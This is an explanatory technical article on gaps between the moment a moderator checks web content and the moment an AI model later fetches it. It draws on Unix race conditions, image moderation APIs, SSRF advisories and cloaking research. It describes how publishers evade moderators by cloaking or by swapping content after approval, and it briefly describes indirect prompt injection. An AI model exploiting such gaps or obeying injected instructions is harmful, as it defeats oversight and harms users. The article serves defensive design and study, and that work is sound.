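# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps when moderators and AI models fetch the same remote content

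## How a safety check and a later use of the same link can come apart

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw occurs when a system checks something and acts on it later, even though it may have changed in between. Computer scientists described the flaw in the 1970s as a problem in operating systems. AI products that read the web can have the same flaw because one program often checks whether a link is safe and another opens it later.

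A user might paste a link to a recipe into a chat with an AI assistant. A moderator, meaning any program or person that judges content before a model or user receives it, opens the link, finds a recipe and approves it. Two seconds later, the assistant opens the link too. This sends a second request to the website's server, which may return a different page to the model. If that page is a scam, the approval is worthless, even though the moderator judged the first page correctly. The two seconds between the check and the use are the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) window.

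### The Unix case

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, gave the flaw its standard textbook treatment, using the Unix operating system. Their main example is a program that runs with administrator privileges on behalf of an ordinary user and saves data to a file the user names. Because the program could write to any file on the machine, it must first check whether the user could write to this one. It makes two calls to the operating system. The first checks whether the user may write to the file, say /tmp/X. If so, the second opens /tmp/X for writing.

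Both calls use the same file name, but the system looks it up again each time. Between the calls, another program can remove the file and attach its name to a different one (in the example, the system's password file). Each call works correctly, but the first program has checked permission on the original file and then opens the password file for writing with administrator privileges.

Bishop and Dilger found this problem in sendmail, a mail program. Their simple scanner flagged 24 suspicious pairs of calls in its source code. After reading the code by hand, they kept five, one of which could let a user read other people's confidential files or mail. They reported it, and the next version of sendmail contained a fix.

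In their analysis, a flaw is exploitable only if there is an interval between a check and the action that relies on it, and an untrusted party can change what the check established during that interval. Code with such an interval is harmless if the file is stored where only trusted users can change it. But Unix finds a file by following a path of directories, so one untrusted directory anywhere on the path makes the whole name untrustworthy.

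*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two classic programming remedies before turning to AI agents (language models that use tools to read content and take actions for a user). The first is to bind early to a stable object. A Unix program can open a file once and keep a file descriptor, a handle that the system ties to the file itself. If the program then checks and uses the file through that handle, renaming files in the meantime does not change which file it gets. The sendmail fix took a similar approach. The second remedy is to make the check and the use one indivisible step, for instance with a single call that creates a file only if no file of that name exists yet. Other programs then cannot intervene between the check and the use.

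Binding early to a descriptor fixes which file the program uses, but someone with permission to edit that file can still change its contents. Bishop and Dilger therefore treat a changed binding and a changed object as separate dangers, and a program that reads a file needs to guard against both.

AI agents don't get either remedy automatically. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) places the agent's window of vulnerability between one tool call and the next, and the older software has no ready-made way to combine the two calls into a single step.

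### A web address is a name too

A link is the address of a page, and what it returns can change. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005), the standard for web addresses, calls links "late-binding": the result depends on the moment of access and "may vary over time or due to other aspects of the interaction". It adds that nobody should expect an address to return the same information later, or even similar information, unless whoever controls the address and the resource behind it guarantees this.

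The content at a web address can change, which is mostly a convenience. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for web requests and responses, gives the example of an address for "the current weather in Laguna Beach", which would be useless if its content never changed. A visitor receives a *representation*, a record of the resource's state at about the time the server composed its message. A moderator can therefore approve only a representation. If a system records that approval under the address, it can later treat content that no one has reviewed as approved.

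In Unix terms, a web address behaves like a file name, and the web has no general equivalent of a file descriptor, so each new request starts again from the address. A server can attach a version label to a response, but the server's operator writes the label, so it is only as trustworthy as the operator. Bishop and Dilger's second condition, an untrusted party with the power to make changes, is met almost by definition when the link leads to a stranger's website, because the stranger controls the content.

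### What a server can tell about its visitor

The "other aspects of the interaction" include which program is making the request. Any program that requests content from a web address is a fetcher: a browser, a moderation service, a crawler that collects pages in bulk, an agent's browsing tool. Fielding's four-line sample request contains the file wanted, the name of the host, the preferred languages (English and Māori), and a User-Agent, which is the fetcher's self-declared name. Here the User-Agent is that of curl, a command-line download program. The server also receives a network address, which it needs in order to send the reply.

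Anyone can copy a User-Agent, so a moderator's fetcher can identify itself as an ordinary browser, and a dishonest crawler can identify itself as Google's. Some companies therefore run verified fetchers, whose identity a site can confirm by a published network address or a cryptographic signature. However, a site that can confirm that a visitor is a safety checker can also serve it different content. Fetchers that try to pass as ordinary visitors also reveal identifying details. WICG's *User-Agent Client Hints*, a proposal from a community group for web standards, aims to reduce the "passive fingerprinting surface" of the User-Agent, meaning the identifying detail that a site receives without asking for it.

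HTTP is designed to let servers use this information when choosing a response. In the copy of *HTTP Semantics* that the web-caching project Varnish keeps with its source code, the rules on content negotiation let a server choose among versions of a page by the visitor's stated preferences, network address or User-Agent. This is intended for harmless uses, such as sending French text to a French speaker. But the protocol doesn't test whether the versions amount to the same page, which depends entirely on the person or algorithm producing the responses.

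### When a verdict carries over

Some notation helps here. Write C(u, f, t) for the content that fetcher f receives from address u at time t, where f covers everything about the visitor that the server can observe. The moderator, m, visits at time t1 and judges

C(u, m, t1).

The AI system's own fetcher, a, visits at time t2, and the model reads

C(u, a, t2).

Only the u is the same. Now let K(x) stand for the part of a copy x on which the verdict depends. For a moderator that looks for violent photographs, K includes the photographs and leaves out the visitor counter at the foot of the page. The verdict carries over only if

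K(C(u, m, t1)) = K(C(u, a, t2)).

If the equation fails, the second copy may still be harmless, but the check is not evidence that it is. The rest of the page can change without invalidating the check as long as the equation holds. Jiang and colleagues use a similar condition to define a vulnerability in agents that click on web pages. The page must change, and the planned action must also end up referring to a different element or value.

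How much does a shorter delay help? It is easiest to see by going from the first copy to the second in two steps:

C(u, m, t1) → C(u, a, t1) → C(u, a, t2).

The content an AI agent fetches from a link can differ from what the moderator checked for two reasons. One is a *difference between fetchers*, where the same address returns different content to two visitors at the same moment. The other is *change over time*, where the same visitor gets different content at a later moment. Shortening the delay between the check and the agent's fetch leaves less time for the content to change, but it doesn't affect differences between fetchers. A server that sends one page to moderators and another to AI agents will do so whether the delay is ten minutes or ten milliseconds. If the moderator's fetcher looks exactly like the agent's, the server can't treat them differently, but the page can still change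 before the agent fetches it.

When a page changes over time, shortening the gap between the check and the later use helps more in some cases than in others. If the owner edits the page at random moments, once a month on average, the chance of at least one edit in a gap of d months is 1 − e^(−d). That is about 3% for one day and less than one in a million for two seconds, while over a year an edit is practically certain. But the formula assumes that the edits are unrelated to the check. It no longer applies if a publisher who means to change the page after approval sees the moderator's request arrive and times the edit to follow it.

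t2 is when the server supplied the copy, but the model may read that copy much later, because many systems keep a cache, a local store of earlier responses. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a tool that gives Claude models access to web pages, says that the tool caches results and so may not return the latest version. Google's equivalent for its Gemini models tries an internal cache first and makes a live request only if the cache has no copy, as PPC Land reported in *Google URL context tool now supports PDF analysis and scaled production use*. t2 can therefore come before t1, as when a moderator approves today's cleaned-up page and the model then reads a copy cached last week, before the cleanup.

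*Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, by the developer rhyannonjoy, gives a small example of such variation. Three requests for the same YouTube address gave Gemini 1,288, 1,291 and 1,570 tokens (the units in which models count text). The developer suspects that the 1,570 count differs because of live fetching versus caching, but three runs are too few to tell.

### Same bytes, different reading

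So far the argument has assumed that two identical copies give the moderator and the model the same thing to look at. They may not. Some program turns the bytes into text or images first, and the two sides may use different programs. Let M(x) be what the moderator extracts from a copy and A(x) what the model extracts. The full condition is then

K(M(C(u, m, t1))) = K(A(C(u, a, t2))),

and it can fail even when the two copies agree to the last byte. This is a *difference in reading*. Cutting the delay does nothing about it, and neither does disguising the moderator.

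Ordinary products read pages selectively to reduce costs. A 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a version in which Claude can write code to filter a page before it enters the model's context, which saves tokens. Suppose a moderator reads an entire article on fraud that includes a sample scam letter with a warning above it. If the filter keeps the letter and drops the warning, the model reads a letter that the moderator judged only together with the warning.

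Two tools from the same company can also treat page content differently. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* (rhyannonjoy) reports that one Claude tool appeared to strip out the code that controls a page's appearance, while in another that code filled all the space allowed for content. This evidence is weak because the results for the first tool rely on the model's own description of what it received.

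### Innocent and hostile causes

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. Jiang and colleagues show the homepage of *Forbes*, where an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page and covers part of it, so the page looks different a moment later. Shops adjust prices to the visitor's country, and newspapers correct their articles. Owners let domain names lapse, and a new owner can then put anything at the old addresses.

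Other mismatches are deliberate. A publisher can wait for approval and then replace the page, or can serve different content to different kinds of visitor, which is called cloaking. Search engines had this problem long before AI models read the web. Whatever the publisher's motive, if two copies differ, approval of the first may not cover the second. The difference alone is very little evidence about the publisher's honesty.

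Language models face one hostile case that has no close parallel in older software. In *indirect prompt injection*, someone tries to make a model act against its user's wishes by placing instructions in content the model retrieves. The model receives both the retrieved page and the user's request as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Willison, in *Claude API*, notes that many vulnerable applications paste untrusted content directly into the user's message. If the assistant can also send email or spend money, a stranger's sentence may lead it to do so. This makes K much larger. A moderator looking for injected instructions has to check even a changed sentence at the bottom of a page, which a moderator looking for violent photographs could ignore.

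### Snapshots and hashes

The surest way to give the moderator and the model the same content is to have both work from one snapshot, a stored copy that no longer depends on the remote server. The address, the visitor and the time of the request then can't cause a mismatch, and only a difference in how they read the snapshot can. An unaltered snapshot fixes the contents as well as the choice of object, while a file descriptor fixes only the choice of object. A saved web page that still loads its pictures from the original site is not a snapshot in this sense, because the site's owner can change the pictures.

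A system that fetches the content twice can compare the copies by cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever any byte does. If the hashes match, the copies are, for practical purposes, identical. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a new advertisement changes a page's hash just as a new set of instructions does. On a busy news site, a rule requiring matching hashes could repeatedly reject harmless copies.

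## An image link sent to a moderation service and to a model

An image is a simpler case than a news page because it is a single file, with no advertisements or visitor counters to change its hash. Suppose an online marketplace lets sellers add a photo to a listing by pasting a link, and a seller links to a picture of a bicycle. The marketplace's application sends the link to a moderation service. After the service approves the image, the application sends the same link to a language model and asks it to describe the bicycle.

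The application sends the link to the moderation service and to the model's provider without downloading the image itself. In the simplest arrangement, the moderation service downloads one copy to judge, and the provider downloads another for the model to read.

One company may run both services. OpenAI's guide to its free moderation endpoint (a web service that other software calls), *Moderation*, has sample code that submits an image either as a web link or as Base64, which represents the file's bytes as text inside the request. For image analysis, OpenAI's models accept those two forms and also the ID of a previously uploaded file. If the application sends a link both times, nothing in the two requests ensures that the moderator and the model receive the same image. OpenAI could reuse the moderator's copy for the model, but it doesn't promise this in its guide to either service, so a careful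 developer should plan for two downloads.

### What other vendors accept

Google documents the model's download more explicitly. Its Gemini API, which lets other software use Gemini models, has accepted ordinary web links as file inputs since January 12, 2026 (Loher, 2026, *Increased file size limits and expanded inputs support in Gemini API*). Google's *File input methods* lists storage for such links as "None (fetched per request)". An application that puts the same link in five requests therefore causes five downloads, and a moderation check passed before the first may not hold for any of them. (The URL context tool, which tries a cache first, is a separate feature.) Google also sells an image moderation service that rates how likely an image is to be violent or adult. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* says the service accepts a web link, encoded bytes, or a file in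 Google's cloud storage.

Microsoft and Amazon offer the moderator a narrower choice. In Microsoft's *QuickStart* for Azure AI Content Safety, a developer can submit encoded bytes, which Microsoft recommends, or the address of a file in Azure's own storage service. AWS's *Image*, the reference page for Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition, likewise lists bytes or a file in Amazon's S3 storage. The marketplace therefore has to copy the image from the seller's link before either service can moderate it. The copy sits in storage that the marketplace controls, so the seller can no longer change it, and Bishop and Dilger's second condition for an exploitable flaw is not met. But this protects the model only if the application sends it that copy, because sending the seller's original link instead reopens the gap.

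According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude models accept an image as a link, Base64 or the ID of an uploaded file, but only Base64 works on Amazon Bedrock and on the Google-managed version in Google Cloud. Anthropic also notes that each request resends the whole conversation history, so a link that passed moderation at the start of a chat may still be in the request an hour later. If a provider downloads linked images again for every request, as Google does, the TOCTOU window grows for as long as the chat continues. An uploaded file avoids this because the application uploads the bytes once and then refers to them by ID.

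### One photo, three arrangements

The table follows the bicycle photo through three designs. The timings are invented for illustration, in seconds after the application starts work.

| | Two downloads | One download, bytes to both | Combined request with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator's copy | Moderation service downloads it at 0.2 | Application downloads it at 0.2 and sends it on | OpenAI downloads it at 0.2 |
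| Verdict reaches the application | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.2, with the answer |
| Model's copy | Model's provider downloads it at 0.9 | Application sends the copy it already holds at 0.8 | Same download or another one: OpenAI doesn't specify |
| Answer reaches the application | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

With two downloads, the window lasts 0.7 seconds, which is negligible if the seller never changes the photo. But the two fetchers can receive different images however short the window is, and the figure assumes that the application calls the model straight away. A marketplace might instead moderate the photo when the seller posts it and call the model when a buyer asks a question the following week. This design guarantees only that the copy the moderation service received at 0.2 seconds passed.

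When the application downloads the photo once and sends those bytes to both services, they are guaranteed to receive the same file. About half a second still separates the moderation check from the model's processing, but the delay no longer matters because neither service fetches anything from the seller's server. If the application stores a hash of the file with the verdict, it can confirm the match later. Google's documentation includes code for the model's half of this design, in which the application downloads a PDF from a web address and passes the bytes to Gemini.

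An application can easily lose this guarantee by accident. Microsoft's image moderation accepts files of up to 4 MB, while Anthropic's own interface accepts images of up to 10 MB after Base64 encoding, which makes a file about a third larger. A 6 MB photo is therefore within Anthropic's limit but over Microsoft's. If the application shrinks the photo for the moderator but sends Claude the original, the two services receive different files, and small lettering that the model can read may be blurred in the moderator's copy. It is safer to shrink the photo first and send the smaller file to both.

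A moderation service and a model can analyze different versions of an image even when they fetch identical bytes. OpenAI resizes some images before its models analyze them. At the "low" detail setting on GPT-6 Astra, an image must fit within 512 by 512 pixels. Claude models also downscale large images, limiting the longer edge to 2,576 pixels on recent models and 1,568 on the rest. Microsoft's moderator and Claude both use only the first frame of an animated file, but a model that processes later frames would analyze images that Microsoft's moderator had not checked.

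A pass also covers less than a developer might assume. OpenAI's moderation model scores 13 categories of harm, but only six apply to images: violence, graphic violence, sexual content and three kinds of self-harm content. If an image is submitted without text, the other seven, including hate and harassment, get a score of 0, which looks like a clean result even though the model has not assessed the image for those categories. In the notation of the previous section, K (the part of the content on which the verdict depends) leaves out a hateful slogan painted on a wall. Using the same download for the moderator and the AI model does not fix this.

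### Scores that arrive with the answer

OpenAI launched the newer, combined request on June 4, 2026, according to *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API* (Vaughan, 2026). The developer adds a moderation setting to an ordinary request for an answer, and OpenAI returns the answer with scores for both the input and the output. The developer doesn't need to call the moderation endpoint separately.

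A flagged image does not stop the request. OpenAI writes in its current guide, "The model still generates normally," and instructs developers to review the scores before they show the output to a user or take any further action. OpenAI describes the scores as signals for the application's own policy and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The scores therefore have no effect unless the application contains code that discards flagged answers.

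Many applications stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes. OpenAI sends the moderation scores only after the full output is available, and by then a user may have read most of it. If a moderation step can't finish, the response may contain an error instead of scores, and an application that looks only for a positive flag would treat that error as a pass. OpenAI's sample code halts on such an error. The current JavaScript version also halts if the response has no moderation results at all, which an earlier version did not do.

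OpenAI doesn't say in the guide whether the combined request downloads the linked image once for both steps. It may fetch the image once and share the bytes, so that the score and the answer refer to the same picture, or the two steps may fetch it separately. This omission isn't evidence of a flaw in OpenAI's system, but a developer who sends a link can't rely on the score describing the image the model read. The combined request guarantees only that, if the moderation steps succeed, the scores come back with the answer, so the application can act on them before it shows or uses that answer.

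Developers have disagreed about whether inline moderation scores are useful. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant objected that the scores don't stop the input from running, so unscreened user content still reaches the model and could get the developer's account banned. Someone confirmed in reply that the model processes the input regardless, and recommended the standalone moderation endpoint for screening content first. Another participant liked the feature for chained requests, where each answer becomes the next input, because inline scores save a call at each step.

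Both positions seem right for different jobs, but if a developer screens first and sends the image as a link, the moderation service and the model still download it separately. Sending the image as Base64 avoids this problem in either mode, because the request already contains the picture and no one has to fetch it from the seller's server.

There is no known public incident in the vendors' guides or in security advisories on AI software of someone swapping an image between an AI moderator's download and a model's. This is only mildly reassuring, because an application that logs links and scores but keeps no images would have no record of a swap, and the marketplace would probably attribute a strange description to a model error. For now, the argument for closing the gap rests on how the requests work and how easy the remedy is.

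### Checking where a link leads

An application that downloads the photo itself takes on a different risk, one with published flaws. A link contains a host name, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into a machine's numeric network address. The domain's owner chooses that address and can pick a private one that only works inside someone's internal network. Software that opens links for strangers may therefore send requests to internal machines that the strangers could not reach themselves. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF).

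The usual defence is to look up the domain name before downloading and refuse any private address. This fails if the downloading program looks up the name again, because the domain's owner can return a public address for the check and a private one for the download, a technique known as DNS rebinding. It has the same structure as the Unix flaw. Here the destination of the request changes, whereas in the marketplace example the picture changed.

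GitHub's *GHSA-R7W7-9XR2-QQ2R* (2026) describes a case in langchain-openai, a package that connects LangChain applications to OpenAI's models. The package downloads linked images to measure them, because an image's dimensions determine how many tokens it uses. A developer who counts only the moderator's and the model's downloads would miss this one. The package's code checked the link, then fetched it in a separate operation with its own DNS lookup.

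The consequences were small because the code passed the downloaded file straight to an image library to extract its dimensions and never returned the contents to anyone. At worst, an outsider could infer whether an internal machine was accepting connections. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 3.1 out of 10, which is low.

Since the repair in version 1.1.14, the software looks up the name once, tests every address that comes back and connects only to an address that has passed. It also no longer follows redirects, which are replies that send a visitor on to another address, because that address would not have been checked. Before version 1.1.9, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562*, the same function fetched any image link without validating it. Version 1.1.9 added a check but did not ensure that the download used the address that had been checked.

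Several other AI projects had the same gap in 2026:

- WeKnora, a framework for answering questions from documents, had a web-fetching tool that checked a link without fully pinning the later connection to the checked address. GitHub's *GHSA-H6GW-8F77-MMMP* (2026) treats this as more serious than the langchain-openai case, because an outsider could reach internal services and potentially take data from them.
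- OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had a check on host names in its browser that DNS rebinding could bypass, as GitLab's *GHSA-xq94-r468-qwgj* (2026) records.
- ContextForge, a gateway between agents and their tools, looked up the name once at the check and again at the connection. The developers had known of the limitation: an August 2026 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* notes that the source code acknowledged it in two places.
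- PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of agents, checked the address for a job's results when a user submitted the job but looked the name up again when the job finished. GitLab's entry describes this as an apparent bypass of an earlier fix. The window there lasts as long as the job does, which for an agent could be hours.

An advisory establishes that particular versions of a program contained a flaw. It isn't evidence that anyone used the flaw against a real system.

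vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a company's own servers, had a related problem that doesn't depend on a second lookup. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) reports that vLLM fetched images and other media from users' links without adequate limits on which machines it would contact. The remedy in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2011* (2026) is a setting in which the operator lists the domains that media may come from. The same advisory explains why operators shouldn't leave the job to the software that manages vLLM from above: that software can't easily distinguish vLLM's own legitimate requests from requests that a malicious user has caused.

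A restriction of this kind depends on working out which host a link names, but vLLM used different code libraries for the check and the download. The libraries could parse the same link differently, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24779 Detail*. The developers fixed this, but NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-0597* reports that the fix could also be bypassed in one of the two download functions, again because the check and the download parsed links inconsistently. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* associates the second fix with version 0.17.0.

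GitHub's *GHSA-2JRP-274C-JHV3* covers an agent framework that accepts links to images, audio, video and documents. The fix includes looking up the hostname before the request and blocking private addresses. An early lookup prevents DNS rebinding only if the connection then goes to the address that the lookup returned. langchain-openai's developers added that step in version 1.1.14.

The contents can still change behind a pinned connection, as they can behind a file descriptor. The seller's public web server would pass every address check described here and could still send the moderator a bicycle and the model something else. If the marketplace downloads the photo itself, it needs a pinned connection to protect its own network. It also needs to send the same stored copy to both services so that the moderator's verdict applies to the picture the model reads.

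## Search engines, phishing detectors and ad reviewers shown a different page

Since at least 1999, dishonest websites have shown search engines a different page from the one they show visitors. A search engine ranks a page by the copy its crawler received, but a person who clicks on the result gets a fresh copy. A seller who shows the moderator a bicycle and the model something else would be doing the same thing to an AI service, with the moderator in the crawler's position and the model in the searcher's.

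Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, trace the term "cloaking" to the early search engine optimization trade. The text that ranked best was often very different from the page a client wanted customers to read, so firms served one to crawlers and the other to people. In an example from May 2011, Wang and colleagues searched Google for a celebrity's Twitter account. The extract under one result matched the search, but clicking on it led to a fake antivirus scam. When they requested the page again, identifying themselves as Google's crawler, the site sent them to its harmless front page.

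Google now defines cloaking as showing users and search engines different content "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". One of its examples is a site that shows search engines a page about travel and shows users a page about discount drugs. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. A newspaper with a paywall may show Google the full article, as long as subscribers see the same content. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google clarified on May 15, 2026 that these existing rules also cover the AI-generated answers in its search engine.

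Google's definition of cloaking depends on intent, but a crawler can only detect differences between copies of a page. In 2006, Wu and Davison proposed a two-step method in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*. The first step downloads each page as a crawler and as a browser and keeps the pages whose copies differ. The second uses a classifier to identify differences in meaning that could deceive a ranking algorithm. Later detectors mostly elaborate on this comparison.

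### How a site recognizes its visitors

Cloaking sites select which page to show based on the visitor's declared name, its network address and its browser's behavior, such as whether it runs the page's scripts. Some also consider how the visitor arrived and whether it has been there before. A site may show its scam only on a first visit, so a moderator who returns to confirm that the page is a scam finds a harmless one.

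For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking packages from underground sellers, with list prices from $167 to $13,188. One package contained a list of more than 50 million network addresses that should not be shown the real page. The list covered 30 security companies as well as hosting providers, search companies and two universities, so a scammer who bought the package didn't have to work out which addresses moderators might use.

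Hackers also cloak pages on sites they have broken into. An owner who types in the site's address sees the usual page, while people arriving from a search engine see the scam.

### Cloaked search results over five months

Wang and colleagues measured cloaking with a crawler called Dagger from March 1 to August 1, 2011. It collected the top 100 results from Google, Yahoo and Bing for trending searches every four hours and for 230 searches about medicines every day. The study covered more than 47 million search results.

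Dagger visited each page twice, first posing as a user who had clicked on a search result and then as Google's crawler. It discarded close to 90% of the pages because their two copies were nearly identical. From the rest, it dropped pages where the copy shown to the user resembled the snippet in the search listing. Finally, it compared the layouts of the two copies of each remaining page, because a blog's text may change every day but its layout rarely does.

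The table gives the average share of results that cloaked.

| Searches | Google | Yahoo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending topics (to May 4) | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.25% |
| Medicines | 9.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

Individual searches varied widely around these averages. For "viagra 50mg canada", 61% of Google's results cloaked, compared with 7% for the median search about medicines. The researchers also inspected 317 pages that Dagger had flagged in Google's results and judged 29 of them (9.1%) benign. Dagger had correctly detected that those 29 pages served crawlers and people different content, but it had misclassified them as cloaking.

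Cloaked results left the rankings faster than other results. Nearly 40% of those for trending searches had dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results. Cloaked results for medicines dropped out more slowly, with 30% gone after two days, compared with 45% for trending searches. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell why a page dropped out, so some may have done so through ordinary changes in ranking.

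The pages themselves lasted longer, and more than 80% were still cloaking after a week. Google was also slow to add warnings. For the same trending searches, the number of results it labeled harmful rose to about two and a half times its initial level within a day and to nearly five times within a week. A missing warning on the first day was therefore very weak evidence that a result was safe. Most cloaked results kept their places for at least 12 hours, and the researchers argue that cloaking is profitable whenever half a day of traffic earns more than it costs to get the page ranked.

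Dagger could copy the name of Google's crawler but not its network address. Wang and colleagues thought this hardly mattered. They reasoned that a scam site has to show the scam to apparent customers, but takes a risk if it also shows it to a suspicious visitor. If it sends the fake crawler a different page, Dagger will detect the difference. To test this, they also visited 20,000 cloaked links from one of Google's own addresses. More than half of the links led to sites that checked addresses, and Dagger had detected every one. However, they seem to have drawn the sample from links that Dagger had already flagged, which weakens the evidence because such a sample can't include links that Dagger missed.

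### Comparing eleven views of a page

*Cloak of Visibility* was written mostly by Google employees, who could send requests from the company's network. They visited every link three times with each of 11 combinations of browser, declared name and network, for a total of 33 visits per link. The combinations ranged from a bare program that identified itself as Google's crawler to a phone browser on a mobile connection.

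The repeat visits showed how much a page changed on its own. A classifier then learned how much further difference between the combinations was normal, using text, layout, screenshots and redirects. The researchers trained it on 75,079 links to popular sites, which they assumed were honest, and 19,867 links to shops selling counterfeit luxury goods, which they assumed were cloaked.

In testing, the system wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular sites and missed 18% of the shops. Some false alarms occurred because a site had revised a page between visits, and the system treated the change as a difference between fetchers. Making all the visits close together would reduce this error. The true miss rate was probably below 18%, because many of the shops assumed to be cloaking were not.

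Invernizzi and colleagues then ran the system on 135,577 new links and found cloaking in 11.7% of Google search results for luxury brands and 4.9% of Google ads for weight-loss products and popular apps. They chose these categories because scammers favor them, so the rates don't represent the web in general. Nearly half of the cloaked ads revealed the real page only to a browser that ran JavaScript, so a simple download would have missed them.

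A false-positive rate of 0.9% is also a bigger problem on ordinary pages. If one page in 1,000 cloaks, then out of 100,000 pages the system would catch 82 of the 100 cloaking pages and flag about 900 honest ones, so roughly eleven in twelve alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the page to a human reviewer, but a system that blocked every flagged page would mostly block honest publishers.

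### Cloaking inside the visitor's browser

A site can also send everyone the same code, which determines what to display once it runs in the visitor's browser. Comparing hashes of the code wouldn't reveal that visitors see different pages, because the hashes would match.

Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *CrawlPhish*, looked for this technique on phishing sites, which imitate banks and other trusted companies to steal passwords and personal details. They analyzed 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019 and found it on 35,067 of them, or 31.3%. The share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019, when 61% of the cloaking sites waited for a sign of a human visitor, such as a click or a mouse movement.

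CrawlPhish forces every branch of the page's code to run, whether or not the visitor meets the conditions, and takes a screenshot of each outcome. If any screenshot looks very different from the page a normal browser displays, it reports cloaking. In a test on 4,000 phishing sites that the researchers had labeled by hand, it missed 1.75% of those that cloaked and wrongly flagged 1.45% of those that didn't. Most of the misses were pages whose code ran past the time limit.

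This method can't reveal a page that the server never sends. Zhang and colleagues changed the crawler's name and address when a request failed, but they had to exclude sites that still refused the crawler. The 31.3% therefore leaves out phishing sites that cloaked successfully on the server.

The researchers also tested the technique against real defenses. They built 150 imitation PayPal sites, 50 for each of three kinds of cloaking, and reported them to Google, PayPal, the US government's computer emergency team and other organizations that handle phishing. The public never saw the sites. After seven days, Chrome and Opera had blocked none of them. Microsoft's Edge had blocked 21, all from the group that required a click on a fake "are you human" test. Microsoft's filter had reacted to those sites' scrambled code, which resembled malware, without getting past the cloaking.

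Cloaking is less useful to a scammer if it also keeps victims out. In a separate study with harmless pages, all 879 participants got past the mouse-movement check and 98% got past the fake test, but only 43% saw the content behind a browser notification request.

### Phishing scanners in 2025

*PhishLumos* (2025) reports that automated scanning services still failed to retrieve the phishing content for 77.0% of the phishing links in its evaluation. Analysts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's national computer security response team, had verified the links by hand.

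Cloaking explains only part of this figure. The breakdown attributes 38.8% of the failures to cloaking or deceptive redirection, which is about 30% of all the links. Another 37.6% were sites that were unreachable or blocked the scanner, and the rest were pages with no clear sign of phishing.

*PhishParrot* (2025) cites a much higher figure from earlier research, which found cloaking code in 96.52% of 2,933 phishing kits. These kits are ready-made packages for building phishing sites, and buyers may not turn on every feature. The three studies count different things, so they don't show whether cloaking has become more common since 2019, but they do make it hard to trust a scanner's clean result on a suspicious link.

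*PhishParrot* also cites a study of 23 security crawlers, which found that their browsers were too alike and their network addresses too limited. Crawling under several names helps little if all the visits come from recognizable machines. The *PhishParrot* system uses a language model to adapt the browser profile to each suspicious link and try to match the site's intended victim. It can still fail if the site requires something the crawler can't imitate, such as an address on a particular company's network.

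### Checking again at the click

In all these methods, the defender visits the page separately from the user. An email filter could shorten the delay between the two visits by checking a link again when the recipient clicks on it, which would catch a page that became a scam after the message arrived. But a site that recognized the filter during the first check can recognize it again during the second.

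Invernizzi and colleagues propose moving the comparison into the user's browser. The search engine would attach to each result a short digest of the page its crawler fetched. After a click, the browser would compare the digest with the page it received and warn the user if they differed substantially. The site can't serve a special copy for the check, because the browser checks the copy the user receives. The check would catch both cloaking and pages that had changed since the crawl.

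The comparison has to tolerate ordinary changes, so a scammer might be able to add one small button without being detected. On news pages, however, an old digest would set off false warnings. In a second version of the proposal, browsers send digests to the search engine anonymously, and the engine crawls the page again before acting. This reduces false warnings but lets dishonest users submit false reports against legitimate sites. Digests of pages behind a login could also reveal private information.

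*Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) describes a user-side detection system the three built. They write that existing approaches could not detect cloaking by network address, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' confidence in Dagger. They also saw cloaking spreading through search advertising.

### OpenAI's reviewer for ads in ChatGPT

Before running an ad, ad companies check its landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks on the ad. Invernizzi and colleagues mention that a dishonest advertiser can cloak this page or replace it after approval.

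OpenAI began reviewing ads when it started testing them in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026 (PPC Land, *OpenAI's new OAI-AdsBot is quietly crawling your landing pages*). Its landing-page crawler, OAI-AdsBot, visits only pages that advertisers have submitted. OpenAI checks these pages for compliance with its policies and may also use their content to decide when an ad is relevant. The crawler's name appears in its User-Agent and OpenAI publishes its network addresses, so it is a verified fetcher.

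OpenAI's guidance requires advertisers to allow its crawler, OAI-AdsBot, and asks them to exempt it from firewalls and tests for human visitors where appropriate, ideally by its User-Agent. The exemption matters because many honest shops block automated visitors, and under OpenAI's *Ad policies*, last updated on November 20, 2026, an ad can't run if OpenAI's systems can't review its page. A shop should also check the visitor's IP address against the published ones, since any program can copy the crawler's name.

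A dishonest advertiser can use OAI-AdsBot's name and addresses to decide when to show a clean page. Even an honest shop has to recognize OAI-AdsBot and treat it differently from other automated visitors, which is the first step in cloaking. In 2016, 4.9% of risky Google ads cloaked, which is evidence that some advertisers will go further and show reviewers a different page. OpenAI's documents describe no case of an advertiser deceiving OAI-AdsBot.

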